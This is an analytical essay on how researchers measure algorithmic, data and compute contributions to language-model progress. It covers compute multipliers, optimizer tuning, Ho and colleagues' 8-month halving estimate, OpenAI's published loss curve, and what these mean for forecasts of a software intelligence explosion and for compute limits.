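Scale dependence also means that the measured speed of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers and assume that the computation used to train them grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models.

The multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at 2× against a dense Transformer, in which every token uses all the weights, so the rate of progress is zero by that measure. The design in this example never improves. The multiplier over the LSTM grows because each model is larger than the last, and an LSTM falls further behind as the scale increases.

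Both rates are correct. The first measures how quickly the gap is growing between the compute an LSTM would need to match the newest model and the compute needed to train that model. The second measures how quickly training compute has fallen for a developer who already uses Transformers, and forecasts usually need this rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accordingly treats the role of scale-dependent improvements as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress. Historical estimates have the same problem, because much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of these changes, according to Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*.

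How much a change appears to help or harm a model also depends on the measure of performance. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention calculation with Sigmoid Attention, the model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower. A compute multiplier based on loss would have greatly understated the harm.

### Do gains from data and model design multiply?

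In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that tested changes to the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one publicly documented model recipe, meaning an architecture with its optimizer and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, a small collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to choose pages.

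The researchers trained models with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. They summarise this as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from recipes. But multipliers combine by multiplication, if they combine simply at all, so a log scale is more suitable for comparing the gains. On that scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times the gain from recipes.

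They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that added one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

Their own multipliers cast doubt on this. If the gains were independent in terms of computation, the joint multiplier should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. They separately measured the joint improvement as 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. On a log scale, that is about 71% of the predicted gain. They did not compare the two results themselves.

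The gap between the product of the separate gains and the joint gain is larger than the stated uncertainty. The low ends of the ranges for the separate yearly gains, once compounded, multiply to 26×, while the high end of the range for the joint gain compounds to 20×. These ranges leave out most of the uncertainty from choosing training settings, so part of the gap could still be an error.

If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, new data alone gives 12×, and changing the recipe as well multiplies that by only 15/12, or 1.25. The same recipe change gives 3.7× on the old data, so the improvements overlap. If the separate gains are instead measured by replacing either the data or the recipe in the 2025 combination, the same numbers mean that each improvement increases the gain from the other. In either case, the Shapley value on a log scale would credit data with 7.0×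 and recipes with 2.15×, which multiply to 15.

The scores are almost additive, but the multipliers are far from multiplying. One possible reason is that the same gain in points corresponds to different amounts of computation in different systems. In the example below, the scores at the full budget are exactly additive. Each system's multiplier is the factor by which its budget could be cut without its score falling below 30.

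| System | Score at full budget | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe and old data | 30 | 5 | 1× |
| New recipe only | 32 | 5 | 2.5× |
| New data only | 34 | 5 | 6.3× |
| Both, with the same slope | 36 | 5 | 15.8× |
| Both, with a steeper slope | 36 | 6 | 10× |

If every system gains 5 points per tenfold increase in computation, the new recipe's 2 points are worth a 2.5× saving in computation (10^(2/5)), and the new data's 4 points are worth 6.3× (10^(4/5)). Their product, 15.8×, matches the joint multiplier. But if a tenfold cut in computation lowers the combined system's score by 6 points instead of 5, the joint multiplier is only 10×. So when score gains add, the savings multiply only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, at the same slope for every combination.

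The 88% figure is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. In the earlier example with improvements A and B, additive effects accounted for 84% of the variance, even though the interaction supplied 25 of the 40 points gained. A formula with 13 adjustable constants would also explain about a quarter of the variance in 49 random scores. The 88% describes the whole grid, while the joint multiplier compares only two of its corners.

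The researchers trained only one model for each cell of the grid, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 12% is interaction rather than chance. The multipliers are more reliable because the curves behind them used at least three random seeds. Some multipliers required extrapolation beyond the measured curves, but the researchers mention this only for the GPT-NeoX recipe and a dataset called the Pile, neither of which is first or last in the series.

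The researchers warn that their results may not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful filtering may help it more. Many changes to training recipes matter mainly because they make very large runs stable or practical, and a run of 10¹⁹ operations is too small to show this benefit. The choice of benchmarks also affects which data looks best. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests, but might do better on a test of programming.

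### Settings tuned for a rival

Every multiplier also depends on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. The best settings for one system are often poor for another.

Suppose an old system needs 120 units of computation with its own best settings, and a new system needs 100 with its own. The true multiplier is 1.2. If researchers remove the change from the new system without retuning, the old system might need 150 units, and this ablation would give a multiplier of 1.5. If they add the change to the old system without retuning, the new system might need 125 units, which would give a multiplier of 0.96 and make the improvement look harmful. Poor tuning can therefore look like an interaction, because it inflates gains measured by removing parts and shrinks gains measured by adding them, just as complementary parts do.

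*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tuning matters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Many of those papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3. In a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW almost twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

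The team then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. The optimizers needed quite different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. Many comparisons give both the same value, which puts one of them at a disadvantage.

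With proper tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. For Muon and Soap, two of the best, the speedup fell from about 1.3× or 1.4× at 130 million weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. Muon was best with moderate amounts of data, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it with eight times the standard amount. Rankings could also reverse near the end of a run, when the learning rate falls, so a multiplier calculated halfway through training can make the wrong optimizer look better.

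Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the apparent conclusion that this improvement fades with scale. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the model's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

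Tuning errors have such large effects because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, as some estimates suggest, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference in computation of about 2/0.05, or 40%. Slightly worse settings in the larger models would be enough to reduce a multiplier of 1.4 to about 1.

Neither study settles whether the advantage fades. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer thoroughly on models of up to about 500 million weights, but used a fitted formula to predict the settings for 1.2 billion. They checked the formula at the larger size with a full search only for AdamW, so its rivals may have had slightly worse settings. Their figure of 1.1× also comes from runs with eight times the standard amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues studied runs that balanced model size and data, so the two results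 may partly describe different conditions.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared dozens of changes to the Transformer, deliberately keeping nearly all settings fixed. They found that most of the changes did not help. Most of those that did were minor, used more weights or computation, or came from the codebase the team was using.

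To check whether fixed settings had caused the poor results, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its original loss. The best lowered it from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard Transformer's 2.182. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap, but the best configurations also changed the design. They made the model slightly larger and cut the number of repeated steps from 16 to 2.

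Narang and colleagues argue that a useful improvement should work without much tuning, and that if settings were the main problem, at least a few of the changes would have happened to suit the ones used. The first point is reasonable for a developer who wants to add something to an existing system. But testing changes with little tuning is a poor way to measure their contribution, because the settings had been developed for the standard Transformer, which put every rival at a disadvantage.

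Zhao and colleagues also kept the settings fixed, and their results show why this can make it hard to tell a bad idea from a bad setting. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two of the 19 variants were significantly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion weights. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion weights with three different random seeds. Because those runs never reached the target, they have no compute multiplier. HybridNorm might still work at that size with a lower learning rate, and Zhao and colleagues accept that different settings could have prevented the failures.

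Gundlach and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by searching for a learning rate for each design, but they tuned few other settings. Their LSTM's best loss was 6.5 with the dropout that an earlier study recommended and 5.9 without dropout, so a baseline can depend heavily on settings taken from earlier work. They concede that a more thorough search could narrow the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, or even change how that gap grows. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

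## How much of AI progress came from compute, algorithms and data?

Developers have trained successive language models with more computation, better algorithms and better data, usually changing all three at once. Several research groups have tried to divide the progress among these causes. They can't rerun the past decade with one cause missing, so they mostly rely on records of models that developers built for other reasons.

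### Effective compute

The usual method of accounting starts from effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = E(t) × C

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, and E(t) is the efficiency of year t's methods relative to those of a reference year. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and methods four times as efficient should perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and the reference year's methods.

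Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes credit easy to divide. If C grows 100-fold and E grows tenfold, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, and computation accounts for two thirds of the growth on a log scale.

This division assumes separability, meaning that E depends on the date but not on C. If new methods help more in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, then part of the growth in effective compute comes from the interaction between methods and scale, and neither produced it alone.

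Economists have used a similar method, called growth accounting, since the 1950s. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% a year, its capital by 4% and its labour by 1%. If capital earns a third of national income and labour earns two thirds, their growth accounts for 4/3 + 2/3, or 2 percentage points, of the growth in output. Economists label the remaining percentage point "technology". In 1957 Robert Solow attributed about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to this remainder.

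The remainder contains everything the economist did not measure, including better management and errors in the data. It shrinks when economists count workers' education as an input, not just their hours. AI researchers usually call their remainder algorithmic progress. It has the same weakness, because they can count the words in a training dataset more easily than they can measure the data's quality.

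### The trend from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, the Penn Treebank and two from Wikipedia. For 231 of the models, they also had the publication date, the number of weights N and the amount of training data D.

They used a scaling law, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a predictable fall in loss as model size, data and computation grow. The fall follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ho and colleagues augmented the law with a trend over time:

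loss = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Better methods increase effective model size at rate a and effective dataset size at rate b. Training a model of size N on a dataset of size D takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at rate a + b. For example, if effective model size and effective dataset size each doubled every 16.8 months while N and D stayed constant, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

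"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, or between 1.8 and 5.3 at the ends of the interval. Training runs grew even faster than algorithms improved, and when the paper divides the gains in performance using Shapley values, larger models and datasets receive 60% to 95% of the credit.

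The study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. It also could not establish whether compute and efficiency are separable, meaning whether new methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale or save more in larger runs. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the one they chose accounted for about 91% of the variance in models left out of the fitting. Versions that allowed different scaling exponents, including exponents that changed over time, accounted for 88% to 91%, so the data fit both possibilities almost equally well.

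The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho concedes that this is false. Ho describes Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could make estimates of the rate of progress much too high or too low. The true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

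The problem arises when a model's scale is correlated with the quality of its developer's methods. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 5 points to a test score, and a large lab uses ten times as much compute as a small one. Over the next year, both labs increase their compute tenfold and make their methods ten times as efficient, so both scores rise by 10 points. A researcher who cannot observe the methods estimates the effect of compute by comparing the two labs in the same year, then credits methods with the rest of the yearly gain.

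| Large lab's methods, relative to the small lab's | Estimated value of ten times the computation | Points left for better methods | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally efficient | 5 points | 5 | 10× |
| Ten times as efficient | 10 points | 0 | 1× (no gain) |
| About a third as efficient | 2.5 points | 7.5 | 1,000× |

The true gain is 10× in every row. Including more models would not correct the error if the correlation remained. The researcher would need separate information about each lab's methods, or experiments that varied compute but kept the methods fixed.

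### Differences between models and progress over time

A later study partly addresses this objection by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and fitted the formula

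log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The period term represents progress shared by all developers, the developer term represents a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computation. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much computation.

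At the frontier, however, computation grew far more. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much computation. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to computation, and put the overall frontier share at 80% to 90%. On a log scale, the 5,000-fold increase accounts for 81% of the combined growth from computation and shared progress.

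Methods also improved quickly. They improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are less than 20 months apart. That is about 3.5× a year, faster than Ho and colleagues' 2.7×. Computation receives most of the credit at the frontier because developers increased it so much.

Across all 809 models, computation accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores. Shared progress accounted for between 3% and 10%, depending on which models the researchers included. These percentages describe differences between models, not how quickly methods improved. In a sample of models released on a single day, shared progress would account for none of the variation, however fast it was. The 809 models were released over only two and a half years, but those at the 95th percentile of computation used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

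A company trying to match existing performance with less computation would see a different history of progress from one trying to build the best model. The computation needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by a factor of almost 8,000 when small developers are included. Better methods must account for these reductions, because the models used less computation than their predecessors.

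The frontier result compares only two models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so the 5,000-fold increase depends on an estimate. OpenAI also did not train it to reason at length before answering, so the comparison misses most of what reasoning models added. Including developer terms does not fully resolve Whitfill's objection, because efficiency could still be correlated with scale among models from the same company. Even after allowing for the release period, efficiency at the 90th percentile of those models was 41 times that at the 10th.

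### Data or algorithms?

The efficiency factor E includes improvements to the data as well as to algorithms. Ho's essay explains why this matters by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but its design does not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

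Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from data. Developers used to train on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter text heavily, choose the mixture of subjects and generate synthetic text for the tasks they care about. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Synthetic data and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can produce very large apparent savings in training computation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training computation, an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency. But BERT had to be trained first, and the two runs together used 103% of the computation needed for BERT alone. Counting only the final run therefore attributes to better methods some of the gain that came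 from earlier computation.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used computation 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers did, the largest developer effect in their results. Microsoft's training data may help explain this, since its Phi models, one of Millidge's examples, relied heavily on synthetic data.

The data-by-recipe experiment in the previous section (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) also supports Millidge at small scales, where better data contributed more than better recipes. Strict filtering may help large models less, because it leaves less text. A large model then has to be trained on the same text many times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Frontier developers also use up to 100 times as much data, relative to model size, as Chinchilla scaling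 recommends.

Ho accepts that data matters but doubts that it explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho thinks scale-dependent algorithms explain part of the rest. But they are a poor explanation for the year before the essay, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks improved data is probably a better explanation for that period.

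Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised a more basic objection, that the headline rates measure different things. The studies above are examples of this.

| What the researchers measured | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Computation needed for a given loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× a year |
| Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, early 2023 to late 2024 (Mertens and colleagues) | 3.5× a year |
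| Smallest run by a major developer that scores 15% on MMLU-Pro, from January 2023 (Mertens and colleagues) | 50× in about two years |
| Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training (Epoch AI) | 10× a year |

The first row leaves out fine-tuning and every later stage of training. The second averages over all developers. The third follows the most efficient model at each date, so it includes the benefits of distillation and of specialising in what the exam tests. Because the rows measure different things, the differences between them are not evidence that the speed of progress changed.

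Ho's figure of 10× a year for efficiency growth is a judgement based on published estimates that range from about 1.1× to 300×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That interval is wide enough to change whether compute or efficiency contributes more. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, and compute and efficiency are separable, then compute accounts for 67% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency doubles each year, 38% when it grows tenfold, and 27% when it grows 50-fold.

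### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might have narrowed this uncertainty. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He released the company's own figures for base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages of training.

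The published measure is log-perplexity, another name for the usual pre-training loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04.

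OpenAI tested 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

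Steady growth in effective compute would not produce this pattern. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. Growth in effective compute must therefore have sped up, or new methods must have changed the slope of the scaling law, unless the measurements are misleading.

OpenAI plots loss against date, so its curve does not show whether the improvement came from more computation or better methods. Raschka asks for the same plot against training computation. If the 2026 models fell on the curve for the older ones, larger runs would explain the improvement. If they fell below it, OpenAI's algorithms or data must have improved, but the plot would not show which. Adding more code to the training data, for example, could lower the loss on OpenAI's code without lowering it as much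 on other text.

The dates are also a poor guide to when the improvements occurred. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation as the baseline for judging others. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then combined two years of research in a model called Spud, completed around March 2026. It could follow Spud with larger runs because it had accumulated unused computing capacity.

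If so, the factor of 7.1 partly reflects a backlog. Averaged over the nine months after February 2026 and the two years before, the fall is about 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate, which would still be an acceleration but a much smaller one. The commenter does not claim to know that this explanation is right. Even if it is, it would not show how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from accumulated research.

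The measurements are also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's logarithms add up to 50 over a passage of 100 tokens, an average of 0.50. If a new system divides the same passage into 80 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the average rises to 0.63. Without a correction, such a change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerated the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

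### What pre-training loss leaves out

Pre-training loss does not measure gains from post-training. Across OpenAI's models, this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

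Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI capabilities began improving faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. Over the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and used more computation on each answer. Because these changes happened together, measures of capability include their combined effect but cannot show how much each contributed.

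Averaging over companies can also hide when a change happened. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts begun in 2024, separates the capability trend by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, by about the same factor, the simpler explanation is that Anthropic gained from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Some observers instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, and the timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from them.

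Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish separately gave some of the information about compute that the loss curves lack. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each, often much less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This limits how much of their improvement could have come from larger runs. Dividing the improvement among compute, algorithms and data would still require the actual figures for these models and the earlier ones they replaced.

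### What this means for forecasts

Whether the sources of progress can be separated matters most when forecasting what would happen if computation stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier could slow significantly. Their formula adds the contributions of computation and shared progress, so shared progress would continue unchanged if computation stopped growing. Leaving aside developers' own techniques, frontier models would then improve at about a fifth of their previous rate. The slowdown would be worse if larger training runs had produced some of the shared progress.

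Suppose E is proportional to C^ε at any given date. The measured yearly gain in efficiency is then

gain at fixed computation × (yearly growth in computation)^ε

If measured efficiency triples each year while computation grows fourfold, and ε is 0.3, growth in computation contributes a factor of 1.5 to the efficiency gain, and without it efficiency would only double each year. A limit on computation would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept finding new algorithms at the same rate.

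This affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many forecasts depend on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

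The models predict an explosion if r is above 1 and diminishing returns if it is below 1. Past efficiency gains came while computation was growing, so they may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson agrees with the objection but thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare their methods every few months or every year. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, an efficiency gain of 3.3×. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5×. Because computation grew only threefold between the two models, it could inflate the gain only a little, whereas a 1,000-fold increase could inflate it much more.

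Even so, efficiency in this example grows 24% more slowly when computation is fixed, because log 2.5 is 76% of log 3.3. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91, below the threshold of 1. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so a modest correction could reverse a forecast. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the measurements needed to calculate it.

Another correction would raise r. Davidson and Daniel Eth point out that many estimates of r assume efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, the numerator is 2.1 times as large, because log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. This would more than offset the reduction in Davidson's example. But Ho's figure includes gains from data and from larger runs, so a forecaster who uses it without removing the effect of growing computation would repeat the original error.

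The answer also depends on whether the gains come from data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who noted that automated researchers could test many changes to data by training models on different versions and comparing the results. This kind of progress could speed up considerably. But web text is limited, and filtering can improve it only so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace new text, so their experiment does not show whether gains from data will continue.

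The same uncertainty affects proposals to slow AI development by limiting training computation. If training efficiency doubles each year, then in three years a run at the limit will match a run eight times as large that uses today's methods. Pachocki proposes several shared limits, including one on pre-training loss, which would account for better algorithms and data as well as larger runs. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that this limit would give developers a reason to seek more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss does not measure.
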